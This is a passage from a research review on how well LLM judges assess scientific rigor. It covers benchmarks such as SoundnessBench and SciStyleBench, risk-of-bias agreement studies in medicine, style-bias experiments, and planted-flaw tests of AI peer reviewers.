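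The papers' writing quality had no clear effect on approval. Judges approved 71.4% of unsound proposals from papers with low presentation scores, 81.0% from those with middling scores and 76.7% from those with high scores. This is only weak evidence that judges don't favor polished writing, because the extraction had already put every proposal into the same tidy format. That shared format may even have contributed to the judges' leniency. In the earlier numerical illustration, a judge that treated polish as a sign of quality became too lenient once every answer was equally polished.

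An experiment on 100 sound proposals gives the most direct evidence that at least one judge, GPT-5.4, assesses substance. Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and metrics with ones from an unrelated field and left the hypothesis unchanged, so the proposed experiments could no longer test it. GPT-5.4's approval rate dropped from 77.0% to 1.0%. It must therefore be judging more than length, layout and confident tone, because a judge that scored only those would have approved about as many proposals as before.

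The result supports only a limited conclusion, though, because a judge can notice that the datasets belong to another field by recognising what the words refer to, without working out whether a suitable dataset would settle the question. GPT-5.4 was also the strictest of the twelve judges, and Ho and colleagues didn't report this test for the others.

Some of the judges' mistakes seem to come from giving a flaw too little weight rather than from missing it. One unsound proposal, for a system called MUTUD, is to train a speech model on sound and video but run it on only one of the two. The hypothesis includes a claim about efficiency, but the plan lists no measure of it. GPT-5.4 pointed out the omission and still rated the rigor as high. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that such measurements "may be implicitly covered".

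In another unsound proposal, a small language model called FreeLM competes with much larger ones on a set of standard tasks. The reviewers objected that FreeLM, unlike the larger models, had been trained on data from those tasks. GPT-5.4 also questioned whether the comparison was fair, but rated the proposal closer to "high" than to "low" on the grounds that it wasn't fundamentally flawed. Judges similarly passed university-level proofs despite identifying substantial errors in them.

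These cases fit either explanation of why judges disagree with experts. The judge may have given familiar benchmarks and a long list of experiments more weight than a flaw it had identified, or it may have underestimated how seriously reviewers take an unfair comparison. The prompt may also have contributed to the disagreement, because it listed "fundamental flaws" as a sign of low rigor and had no rating between low and high.

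### Formal appraisal tools in medicine

Medical researchers have spent years trying to turn "the method is sound" into explicit steps. Before they combine clinical trials in a systematic review, they rate each trial's risk of bias, meaning the chance that its design or conduct distorted the result. The standard tool for randomised trials is RoB 2, from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes such reviews. It covers five domains:

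- how the trial assigned patients to treatments
- departures from the intended treatment
- missing outcome data
- measurement of the outcome
- selective reporting of results

For each domain in RoB 2, a reviewer answers signalling questions, such as whether the people measuring the outcome knew which treatment each patient had received. Decision rules then convert the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. This makes RoB 2 similar to a rubric with detailed anchors, although many of the questions require judgment.

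*Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) compared o3's RoB 2 ratings of 50 trials with the consensus ratings of three reviewers and with the ratings published in the original systematic reviews. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) measured how well three trained reviewers agreed with one another before discussion. The first two columns of kappas below come from the first paper, and the last column comes from the second.

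| RoB 2 domain | o3 and the panel | Original review authors and the panel | Three trained reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment to treatment | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Departures from treatment | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Missing data | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| Measurement of outcome | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| Selective reporting | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Overall | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.57 |

In three of the five domains, o3 agreed with the panel slightly more than the original review authors did, but with only 50 trials, most of these differences are well within the margin of error. The last column shows that people who have trained together can agree much more closely. Even they often disagreed about departures from the intended treatment, where o3's agreement with the panel was close to chance.

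Kappa understates one difference between o3 and the original authors. The panel rated 11 trials as high risk, and o3 and the authors each identified 5 of them. However, o3 also rated 12 of the other 39 trials as high risk, while the authors rated only one that way. That gives o3 a d′ of about 0.4 and the authors about 1.8. The counts are small, but they suggest that o3 was stricter without being better at finding the biased trials.

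Other comparisons found low agreement on the overall rating. *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 2's ratings of 100 trials with Cochrane's published ratings. Kappa was 0.22 overall, and ranged from 0.10 for selective reporting to 0.31 for missing data. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on another 100 trials and found overall kappas between 0.06 and 0.13. According to the paper, human reviewers typically reach only 0.15 to 0.20 with this risk-of-bias tool. The models in all these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

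The direction of the errors varied by model, so judges of scientific method are not always lenient. Claude 2 and the Cochrane reviewers gave opposite ratings in 18 cases, and Claude 2 gave the lower risk in 16 of them. Most of the models that Nyrhi and colleagues tested erred towards finding problems, but their strictness differed widely. Gemini Flash 2.0 rated as high risk only 5% of the trials that the published reviews had rated that way, and 1% of the rest. For o3, the figures were 55% and 22%. The d′ values, which measure how well a model separates high-risk trials from the rest, are about 0.7 for Gemini Flash 2.0 and 0.9 for o3, so the two models differ mostly in their threshold for rating a trial as high risk.

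### Finding the facts and weighing them

The appraisal tools also help show where the judges go wrong. Lai, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, had o3-mini rate 29 trials twice and examined its 74 disagreements with Cochrane's reviewers. In 19, o3-mini and the reviewers had taken different facts from the trial report. In the other 55 (74%), o3-mini had found the same key facts but drawn a different conclusion from them, and open criteria depend heavily on how a judge weighs the facts.

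In the study by Huang and colleagues, the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched the reviewers on 83% of the signalling questions. It was less reliable at turning its answers into ratings. For a group of 20 trials, its ratings for departures from the intended treatment matched the reviewers' 55% of the time. When Huang and colleagues instead applied RoB 2's decision rules to the judge's answers, agreement rose to 95%.

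That improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the reviewers had rated 19 of the 20 trials as high risk in this domain, so a judge that always answered "high" would also have scored 95%. But the comparison shows that the judge's ratings often contradicted its own answers, even though it had instructions for combining them. Software can apply fixed rules like these more dependably. The same change raised agreement on outcome measurement from 76% to 85% and made no difference to the ratings for assignment to treatment.

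Agreement also tends to be higher on narrower questions. Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, tested GPT-4o on 75 trials with Cochrane's older tool, RoB 1. Its kappa with the published ratings was 0.54 for bias from randomisation and 0.22 for overall bias. The gap is partly due to how the overall rating is set, since a single high-risk domain makes it high and one mistake can therefore change it. GPT-4o also saw only the methods section, while the original reviewers could consult the whole paper and other documents.

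Judges may agree more closely with researchers when the assessment tool is simpler, but the evidence is limited. Nyrhi and colleagues found kappas of 0.27 to 0.39 with RoB 1, well above those for RoB 2, although they used different trials for each tool. *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models* (Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with ROBUST-RCT, a newer tool designed to be easier to apply. The models' agreement with the consensus of three medical students ranged from 0.46 to 0.69.

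Those figures use a different statistic, Gwet's AC2, which often runs higher than kappa when most ratings fall in one category. Nyrhi and colleagues reported both statistics for RoB 1, with AC2 values of 0.51 to 0.55. Vidor and colleagues also used only nine trials. For studies of diagnostic tests, which have their own appraisal tool, *Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2* (2025) reports accuracies of 67% to 77%, counting an answer as correct only if the reasoning was correct too.

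### How far reviewers' labels count as truth

All these results assume that the human ratings are correct. In SoundnessBench, the ICLR reviewers had read the full papers, so their soundness scores may reflect experimental results that the judges never saw. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to label 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and experiments alone, with one researcher per proposal.

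The published percentages imply that these experts agreed with the reviewers on 260 of the 327 proposals, a kappa of about 0.53. The experts were stricter, rejecting 50 of the 119 proposals that the reviewers' scores marked as sound and accepting 17 of the 208 marked as unsound. Some of the 50 may come from papers whose strengths became visible only in the results.

The judges were about as lenient when measured against the experts' labels as against the reviewers'. Under the standard prompt, they approved 65.3% of the proposals that were unsound by the reviewers' labels and 64.8% of those that were unsound by the experts'. They approved 63.3% even of those that were unsound by both. Noise in the reviewers' scores therefore can't account for the high approval rate.

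The choice of labels matters more when measuring how well the judges tell sound methods from unsound ones. On these 327 proposals, the judges' average rates give a d′ of about 0.6 with the reviewers' labels and about 1.0 with those of the experts, who had read the same text as the judges.

The experts' judgments had a d′ of about 1.6 when measured against the reviewers' labels. On the same proposals, the best judge, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 1.3, and most of the others were well below 1. The proposals therefore contain information about soundness that most of the judges failed to use. But some of the experts may have known the papers, and Ho and colleagues caution that the exercise doesn't establish an upper limit on human performance.

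Most of the extra rejections under the strict prompt look like mistakes, rather than cases where the judges found real flaws that reviewers had missed. Ho and colleagues tested this by looking only at sound proposals from papers that had passed further rounds of selection for special presentation at the conference. Under the strict prompt, the judges still rejected 61.3% of these, compared with 63.8% of all sound proposals.

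Human reviewers also rely on surface cues. Huang and colleagues quote a Cochrane review that gave a trial the benefit of the doubt on its randomisation because an experienced investigator and trial network had run it. A judge that marked the trial down for leaving out the details would have disagreed with the human label but followed the tool more faithfully.

*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) compared what human and AI reviewers of machine-learning papers write about. When listing weaknesses, human reviewers emphasised clarity and novelty more, while the AI system that Teo and colleagues built emphasised validity. If clarity also influences human reviewers' soundness scores, an AI judge could agree with them more by rewarding clear writing.

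Published ratings also contain errors and debatable calls. Lai and colleagues found what appeared to be a typing mistake in the Cochrane ratings of one trial, affecting three domains. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues reread the original reports for the 18 cases in which Claude 2 and Cochrane had given opposite ratings. They sided with Cochrane in 6 cases and with Claude 2 in none. In the other 12 they would have chosen the middle rating, so Claude 2's errors in those cases were smaller than its disagreement with Cochrane suggested.

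Shared conventions may account for much of the agreement between people. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues describe a study by Minozzi and colleagues in which four trained raters used RoB 2 and its official guidance to assess trials on a single topic. Their kappa for the overall rating was −0.15 in a pilot round and rose to 0.42 after they wrote a document setting out how to apply the tool to that topic. This suggests that some of the disagreement comes from unwritten conventions, and that a judge given only the official guidance has little chance of matching any particular group of reviewers.

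Papers withdrawn by their authors offer a standard that depends less on reviewers' opinions, because the authors themselves have acknowledged a serious error in the withdrawal notice. Teo and colleagues ran four AI review systems on a set of such papers. Even the best system, built on Claude Sonnet 4, raised a concern similar to the acknowledged error in only 26% of cases, and the others did so in 5% to 18%. The systems had been designed for machine-learning conferences, but many of the papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, and some of the notices were vague. A review can also be useful without mentioning the error that led to the withdrawal.

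## Experiments that change the style and keep the substance

To test whether style affects a judge's scores, researchers rewrite an answer to change only its style, then have the same judge grade both versions with the same prompt. Judges often score an identical text differently on different runs, so one changed score means little, but a consistent difference over many answers must come from the rewriting.

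Language models usually do the rewriting in these experiments, and they must leave the substance intact. A model that makes an argument sound bolder may also drop a condition or add a claim, so careful studies have people compare the versions. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), six graduate students rated 500 pairs of original and rewritten answers on whether the rewriting had preserved the facts, logic and completeness.

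### Fifteen versions of each research idea

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, applied this design to scientific ideas. Their benchmark, SciStyleBench, contains 600 ideas from conference papers on subjects including computer science, biology and economics. The judges score every idea on novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity, all of which are open criteria. The benchmark has 15 versions of each idea, with the rewriting done by DeepSeek-V3:

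- Three serve as references: the original text, a paraphrase, and a plain version without rhetoric.
- Five change only the style, making the idea wordier, grander or more confident, or stressing its novelty or its practical uses.
- Three change the substance. The "hollow" version loses its supporting content but stays persuasive, the "flawed" version gains logical weaknesses, and the "enriched" version gains real information.
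- Four combine these changes, such as a flawed idea presented with great confidence.

Judges graded all 9,000 texts in three settings: with no background literature, with papers from the idea's field, and with 50 papers retrieved for that particular idea.

The benchmark has three measures. The first, the style bias index, compares each restyled version with the paraphrase and the plain version:

style bias = average of |(restyled − plain) − (paraphrase − plain)|

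The plain score cancels out, so the index is the average absolute difference between the scores of the restyled version and the paraphrase. It is zero if style makes no difference. It can't show whether a style raised or lowered a judge's scores, and random variation in the scores also increases it.

The second measure, the substance recognition rate, is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the better idea a higher score. These pairs compare enriched versions with plain ones, and plain versions with hollow or flawed ones. The third, the adversarial win rate, is the same share for pairs in which a strong idea in plain language is paired with a weak one presented persuasively. Ties count as failures on both measures. A judge that guesses and never gives a tie would score about 50%, while one that gives every version the same score would get 0%.

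Across the three settings, four general-purpose judges that scored the ideas directly averaged 0.566 for style bias, 0.504 for substance recognition and 0.554 for adversarial wins. The results behind these averages differ greatly, as those without background literature show. The last two judges in the table specialise in scientific reviewing.

| Judge | Style bias | Better substance recognised | Plain substance beats packaged weakness |
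|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.354 | 2% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.780 | 86% | 94% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.308 | 51% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.487 | 76% | 75% |
| OpenReviewer | 0.494 | 16% | 61% |
| AI-Scientist-Llama3.1-8B | 0.478 | 45% | 72% |

The smallest judge, Qwen3.5-4B, recognised better substance most often, so size doesn't determine how the judges rank. Llama-3.1-8B recognised it in only 2% of pairs, far below the rate expected from guessing. It must have rated the two versions equal or preferred the worse one almost every time, but the rates don't distinguish between these cases.

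Ties may also explain why Qwen3.5-27B did worse than the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. The larger model's low style bias suggests that it gave similar scores to different versions of an idea, and every tie counts against it. The smaller model was more sensitive to both style and substance. The larger model's worse result may therefore reflect coarser scoring rather than a weaker understanding of the ideas.

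Background literature seems to have made some judges' scores more uniform. When DeepSeek-V3.2 was given papers retrieved for each idea, its style bias fell from 0.487 to 0.202, but its substance recognition also fell, from 76% to 40%. OpenReviewer, the extreme case, gave nearly equal scores to everything when it was given literature from the idea's field. Its style bias was only 0.078, but it never scored the better idea higher in either kind of comparison.

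### When style changes the quality

Two annotators compared a few hundred of the SciStyleBench rewrites with their sources and judged that about 93% preserved the scientific substance and about 90% were of the same quality. The figures were lower, at 87.5% and 82.5%, for the version that combined grand claims with emphasis on novelty and applications, so a faithful judge should have scored some of those rewrites differently from their sources.

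Scores for clarity moved most, with a style bias of 1.185, followed by feasibility at 0.702. If these figures cover the same judges and settings as the overall average of 0.566, the other three criteria, including rigor, averaged only about 0.31, and clarity accounts for about two fifths of the overall index. Much of the change in clarity scores may be legitimate, because a grand narrative can make an idea harder to follow. A change in feasibility scores is harder to justify, since rhetoric doesn't make an experiment easier to run, although the wordier version may have included details that made the plan look more practical.

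Formatting can also help readers, so the size of a judge's preference matters. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers in plain prose with the same content in Markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and bold text. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. The sample is small, but it suggests that most of these judges valued formatting much more than its help to readers justified.

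### Warning the judge about style

Ji and colleagues also trained a small module to process each idea before the judge scores it. The module labels the style, estimates how far the text departs from neutral writing, and adds an instruction, such as not to reward elaboration. The judge is unchanged. With this module, the four general-purpose judges averaged 0.501 for style bias, 0.759 for substance recognition and 0.899 for adversarial wins. Prompting the judges to consider style before scoring, without the module, gave 0.581, 0.551 and 0.571, little better than no intervention.

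The module reduced style bias much less than it improved the other two measures. The whole reduction in average style bias came from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-4B, while style bias increased in Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V3.2.

The adversarial win rate is also easy to raise without assessing substance any better. In every adversarial pair, the weak idea has persuasive packaging and the strong one doesn't, so a judge that marks down any idea with persuasive packaging would always win. Something like this happened when a large language model, instead of the trained module, wrote the style warnings. Qwen3.5-4B then won every adversarial comparison, but its substance recognition fell from 80% to 50% and its style bias doubled.

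The trained module avoided this overcorrection and raised Qwen3.5-4B's substance recognition to 89%. Part of that gain may still come from detecting persuasive tone, which the hollow ideas have and the plain ones lack.

### Confident and hesitant papers

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of style on reviews of complete research papers, and their results show the direction of that effect. They took 504 papers submitted to the ICLR conference, half of them accepted, and had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a hesitant version of each. In another pair of versions, one imitated the richer vocabulary of native English writers and the other the narrower vocabulary of non-native writers, without adding mistakes. Six judges reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10.

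Whether the English was "native" or "non-native" made little difference. Depending on the judge, the "native" version scored higher 0.9 to 1.3 times as often as the "non-native" one did. Confidence had a consistent effect (see table).

| Judge | Confident version scored higher | Hesitant version scored higher | Average scores (confident, hesitant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6, 3.5 |
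| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6, 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7, 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 52% | 9% | 7.2, 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL (235B) | 36% | 10% | 8.0, 7.7 |
| GLM 4.7 (358B) | 55% | 19% | 6.1, 5.3 |

Small average differences can still change decisions. With a pass mark of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would accept the confident version and reject the hesitant one for 21.0% of the papers, and do the reverse for 2.8%. The average gap between its scores for the two versions is 0.4 points, slightly smaller than the typical variation between its repeated reviews of the same paper, so an author would probably not notice the effect in any one review.

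The judges mostly marked down hesitancy rather than rewarding extra confidence. All six scored the hesitant versions significantly below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident ones significantly above them. The hesitant versions also differed more from normal writing, with 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions.

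Some of this penalty could be reasonable. "The method appears to improve accuracy" claims less than "the method improves accuracy", and a reviewer might infer that the evidence is thin. Macharla Vasu and colleagues instructed the rewriting model to keep the scope and evidence of every claim, and their automated checks found that the content had largely survived. But the hesitant versions had the lowest score for factual consistency, at 0.895 out of 1, compared with 0.965 for the confident ones. Removing the hedging and emphatic expressions raised their score to 0.935. Hedging doesn't change a paper's experiments, so it should affect a criterion about the soundness of the method much less than one about the strength of the claims. But the judges' comments on methodology and theory were also more favourable for the confident versions.

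A judge can be swayed by tone and still respond to substance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored the confident version by the highest ratio, 7 to 1, but its scores for the original papers were also the closest to the human reviewers'. By the study's measure of alignment, it matched the reviewers (0.882) better than they matched each other (0.835). Given a random accepted paper and a random rejected one, it would score the accepted one higher about 71% of the time. Changing the style shows that such a judge is biased, but not how much the bias affects its usual scores.

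### Grading students on content alone

Presentation was arguably part of the judges' task in the peer-review study. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, Danve and Shaw, 2026) excluded it with a prompt that told the judges to grade only the correctness of the content, and explicitly not to penalise grammar, spelling, informal language or writing style.

Researchers wrote correct answers to 20 mathematics questions, 20 Python programming tasks and 20 essay prompts, then made three altered versions of each answer. One had grammar and spelling errors, one used informal language, and one used phrasing typical of non-native speakers. The informal solution to an equation, for instance, ends with "boom x = 4". Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded all the answers from 1 to 10. The table gives the average number of points that the altered essays lost.

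| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six penalties are statistically significant. In mathematics and programming, only one of the twelve comparisons is significant. In that comparison, Qwen deducted 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics, but with so many comparisons, this result could be due to chance.

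We would expect this contrast if judges rely on presentation when they can't easily check the substance. A judge can confirm that x = 4 however the answer is written, but it can't check the quality of an argument in the same way. The contrast could also have two other causes. An essay's argument depends on its wording, so casual language may have made some of the reasoning less precise. In mathematics, the judges' scores had almost no correlation with the marks that Jadhav and colleagues had assigned, and both judges gave most answers nearly perfect marks, which would make them look fair to informal writers even if they weren't.

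The experiment shows that telling a judge to ignore style isn't enough to make it do so. All the original answers were good, with assigned marks between 7 and 10, so we can't tell from this experiment whether these judges would have detected a wrong answer in any style.

### Giving the worse answer the better style

A more demanding test improves only the style of the worse answer, so a judge that relies on appearance should choose it. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had seven judges compare a correct answer with one containing a planted error. Other versions of each pair used more formal language or padded the wrong answer to about twice its length. A judge got credit only if it chose the correct answer in both the plain pair and the altered one.

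On 245 difficult pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned this credit 85% of the time for both kinds of change. GPT-4o-mini earned it 16% of the time for formal language and 11% for padding. But GPT-4o-mini detected only 12.5% of the fabricated facts in these pairs, so it would have missed most of the errors anyway, and its low rates don't mean that style misled it in most cases. Li and colleagues had also selected the pairs because at least one of the judges got them wrong.

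Llama-3.3-70B earned credit 74% of the time when the wrong answer was written in formal language, but only 32% of the time when it was padded. To earn credit in either test, the judge also had to choose correctly between the unaltered answers, so the gap must come from the altered versions. Padding evidently misled this judge far more often than formal language did.

Style can also influence a score through the rubric. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is Canberra. The wrong answer fails the correctness criterion but meets two style criteria, so it scores higher than the right answer, which meets only the correctness criterion. The judge has applied every criterion correctly, and the fault is in the rubric.

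Yang and colleagues tested how style affects judging, using pairs of answers from an existing benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and rubrics written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The better answer was always concise, while the worse one was concise, detailed in plain text, or detailed with Markdown formatting. The judge's accuracy generally fell when the worse answer was detailed, with or without Markdown, and fell most on general chat and safety questions. Part of the drop may come from detailed answers meeting more of the criteria.

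To fix this, they test whether each criterion is necessary. A model writes the best answer it can while violating the proposed criterion, then edits that answer to satisfy the criterion. If the edit doesn't improve the answer, they drop the criterion. For a question about which of four numbers is prime, this test removed a requirement to check the options in at least two separate steps, because a one-step explanation was just as good. Rubrics built with this test made the judge less sensitive to the style of the worse answer.

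Better rubrics also helped the weaker judge more. On JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with objective labels, the full method raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from 67% to 79% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from 78% to 81%. The gap between them shrank from about 10 points to 2 without any change to GPT-4.1-mini itself.

### Small judges with and without reasoning

Reasoning before the verdict gives a judge another chance to check the substance. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three small Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which chose the better of two answers. The table shows their accuracy on difficult chat questions, many of which include a worse answer that looks convincing. Guessing would give 50%.

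| Judge | No help | With a rubric | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.5% | 44.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.6% | 49.7% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.1% | 68.9% | 78.8% |

The rubrics told the judges to put correctness first and ignore length. They helped the 4-billion-parameter model, but reasoning helped it about twice as much. Neither helped the smallest model much. That model sometimes failed to give a verdict in the required format. If the accuracy scores count those failures as errors, then with a rubric or with reasoning it was right in almost exactly half of the verdicts it did give in that format. But on safety questions, which depend on following a stated policy, the rubric helped the two larger models more than reasoning did.

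Jayarao and colleagues tested the effect of length only on the 4-billion-parameter model, by having another model lengthen the worse answer. On the difficult chat questions, this changed 41% of the judge's verdicts when it judged without reasoning and 28% when it judged with reasoning. Adding an irrelevant sentence about an assistant's volunteer work changed only 16% and 11%. The effect of length is therefore much larger than the judge's general instability would explain, although the two tests used different samples.

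On reasoning questions, lengthening the worse answer changed 12% of verdicts when the judge did not reason and 5% when it did, about as many as the irrelevant sentence changed (16% and 3%). Length therefore had little special influence on questions where the judge could work out the answer. On the chat questions, reasoning reduced the influence of length, but padding alone could still change more than a quarter of the verdicts.

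## Experiments that plant flaws and keep the style

Researchers can also break one step of a sound answer's reasoning or method while keeping its style the same. A judge that applies a criterion about rigor should score the damaged version lower. SciStyleBench's flawed ideas and SoundnessBench's mismatched datasets are simple examples of this design. *MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for testing judges, traces the design to work by Ribeiro and colleagues in 2020 and to FBI, a checklist-based test of judges from 2024.

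### Three ways to fail

If a planted flaw doesn't lower the score, the judge may have missed the flaw, or noticed it and ignored it when choosing a score. A low score alone doesn't show that the judge caught the flaw, because some judges mark everything down. The hypothetical judges below grade 100 sound proofs, and a copy of each with a planted error, from 0 to 10.

| Invented judge | Names the planted error | Claims an error in the sound proof | Average score, sound | Average score, flawed |
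|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the error | 5% | 5% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Notices it but keeps the score | 90% | 5% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Marks everything down | 90% | 85% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Applies the criterion faithfully | 90% | 5% | 8.0 | 4.0 |

Researchers need each judge's scores and comments on both versions of a proof. They couldn't tell the first two judges apart from scores alone, or the last two from results on the flawed proofs alone.

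Real judges can behave like the third one. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted errors, such as a skipped laboratory check, in the records of AI agents that handle patient files. Judges that saw only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct records as unsafe, and they flagged the faulty ones no more often. Ghafouri therefore subtracts the share of correct originals flagged from the share of faulty records flagged. Here the difference was about zero.

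A comment also has to object for the right reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested small judges on answers that relied on a clause no longer in force. Qwen2.5 14B flagged 62% of these answers, but only 33% for the right reason. A Gemma model flagged 76%, but only 24% for the right reason. The right-reason figures are rough, because the automatic check of the reasons agreed with a human on 35 of 50 replies.

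### Damaged logic in full papers

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, treat a paper's logic as a hierarchy. The method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions together support a finding, which is what the paper claims to contribute. A finding is sound only if every link holds. Dycke and Gurevych planted flaws only in the links from results to findings, because a reader can check those using the paper alone, while checking the method takes outside knowledge.

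They used 133 accepted papers from AI conferences. GPT-4o-mini made up to three damaged copies of each:

- An edit to a finding turns a correlation into a cause, reverses the direction of a causal claim, or drops a condition.
- An edit to a conclusion adds a result that the experiments never produced.
- An edit to a result weakens or negates it, so that the conclusion no longer follows.

One paper, for instance, reported a 5% gain in accuracy on a set of mathematics problems. The damaged copy added a claim of a greater improvement, 7%, which no experiment supported.

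For comparison, another model made copies with harmless edits. The edits switched between active and passive voice or between American and British spelling, added small language errors, or changed the layout. There were 391 damaged copies and 540 harmless ones. Each judge reviewed every version, and Dycke and Gurevych measured how each review differed from that of the original paper in the number of soundness-related topics it raised, its share of positive statements, and its overall score.

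The study tested five general models, some with a general prompt and again with the conference's own guidelines, and three specialised reviewing systems. After correction for multiple testing, none of the twelve set-ups reacted significantly more to the damaged logic than to the harmless edits on any of the three measures. Before correction, 2 of the 36 comparisons were significant, about as many as chance would produce.

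The effect size, z, is the difference between the average effects of damaging and harmless edits, divided by the standard deviation of the harmless edits' effects. The table shows z averaged over the three measures.

| Judge | z, general prompt | z, conference guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.078 | not reported |
| Phi-4 | 0.072 | 0.029 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.063 | 0.053 |
| DeepSeek-14B | 0.063 | 0.051 |
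| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.018 | 0.044 |

Among the specialised systems, Reviewer2 reached 0.126, DeepReviewer 0.042 and TreeReviewer 0.040. Damaged logic changed even Reviewer2's reviews by only about an eighth of the usual fluctuation from harmless edits.

Dycke and Gurevych also simulated an ideal reviewer by paraphrasing existing reviews, adding a comment on the planted flaw and lowering the score. This simulated reviewer reached 1.702. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the real judges, because the simulated reviewer repeated nearly all its other statements from one version to the next. The real judges rewrote much of their reviews even after harmless edits, with an overlap in statements of only 0.27 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. This variation could hide a small reaction to the flaws, but probably not a large one. By a rough calculation that treats the edits as independent, a single test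 on this many copies would usually detect an effect about a fifth the size of the usual fluctuation.

The planted flaws vary in seriousness. Three researchers judged that 90% of the edits they checked damaged the paper's soundness, but their chance-corrected agreement on this was only 0.20. One edit changed a claim of outperforming text-only systems and earlier speech-based methods into a claim of outperforming all existing models. A human reviewer might object to that in one sentence and leave the score unchanged. *FLAWS* (2025), another planted-error benchmark, notes that human experts can also miss major errors and recommend acceptance.

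### Finding errors and rating papers

Later models still miss most of these flaws when they review a whole paper. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) tested several reviewing systems on 115 of the damaged papers and counted a flaw as detected if the review listed it among the weaknesses. Three systems built on the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 detected 15% to 21% of the flaws, and four built on an 8-billion-parameter model detected 2% to 27%. Fang and colleagues trained the best of these four, ProReviewer, to keep a log of claims and evidence while reading, and this procedure let it detect more flaws than the systems built on the much larger model. ProReviewer sometimes logged an error but left it out of the review.

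Detection rates are much higher in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), which planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 60, and Gemini 3 Flash, one of the cheapest models, caught 36. But GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak didn't check how many were correct, so the result doesn't show how well GPT-5.5 can tell a flawed paper from a sound one.

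The difficulty also depends heavily on which errors are planted. Litvak discarded a first set because the models found the errors too easily, and made the second set harder partly by deleting information. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) found a similar weakness in medical reports: judges caught most of the planted false findings but undercounted missing findings.

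How many planted errors a judge detects also depends on its instructions. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers and checked that each paper still contained the evidence against its errors. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-124B, detected 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when the prompt also told them to cross-check the paper's claims. *FLAWS* describes the same pattern in a small 2023 study of GPT-4. A test that asks a judge to search for errors therefore overstates what it would notice while rating rigor.

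These two models' scores would not have been much use either. On unaltered papers, their average scores stayed between 7.0 and 8.1 out of 10, whether human reviewers had given the papers an average of 3.4 or 6.8. Since the models barely separated clear rejections from clear acceptances, they would be unlikely to deduct much for one planted error.

### One flaw in an experiment design

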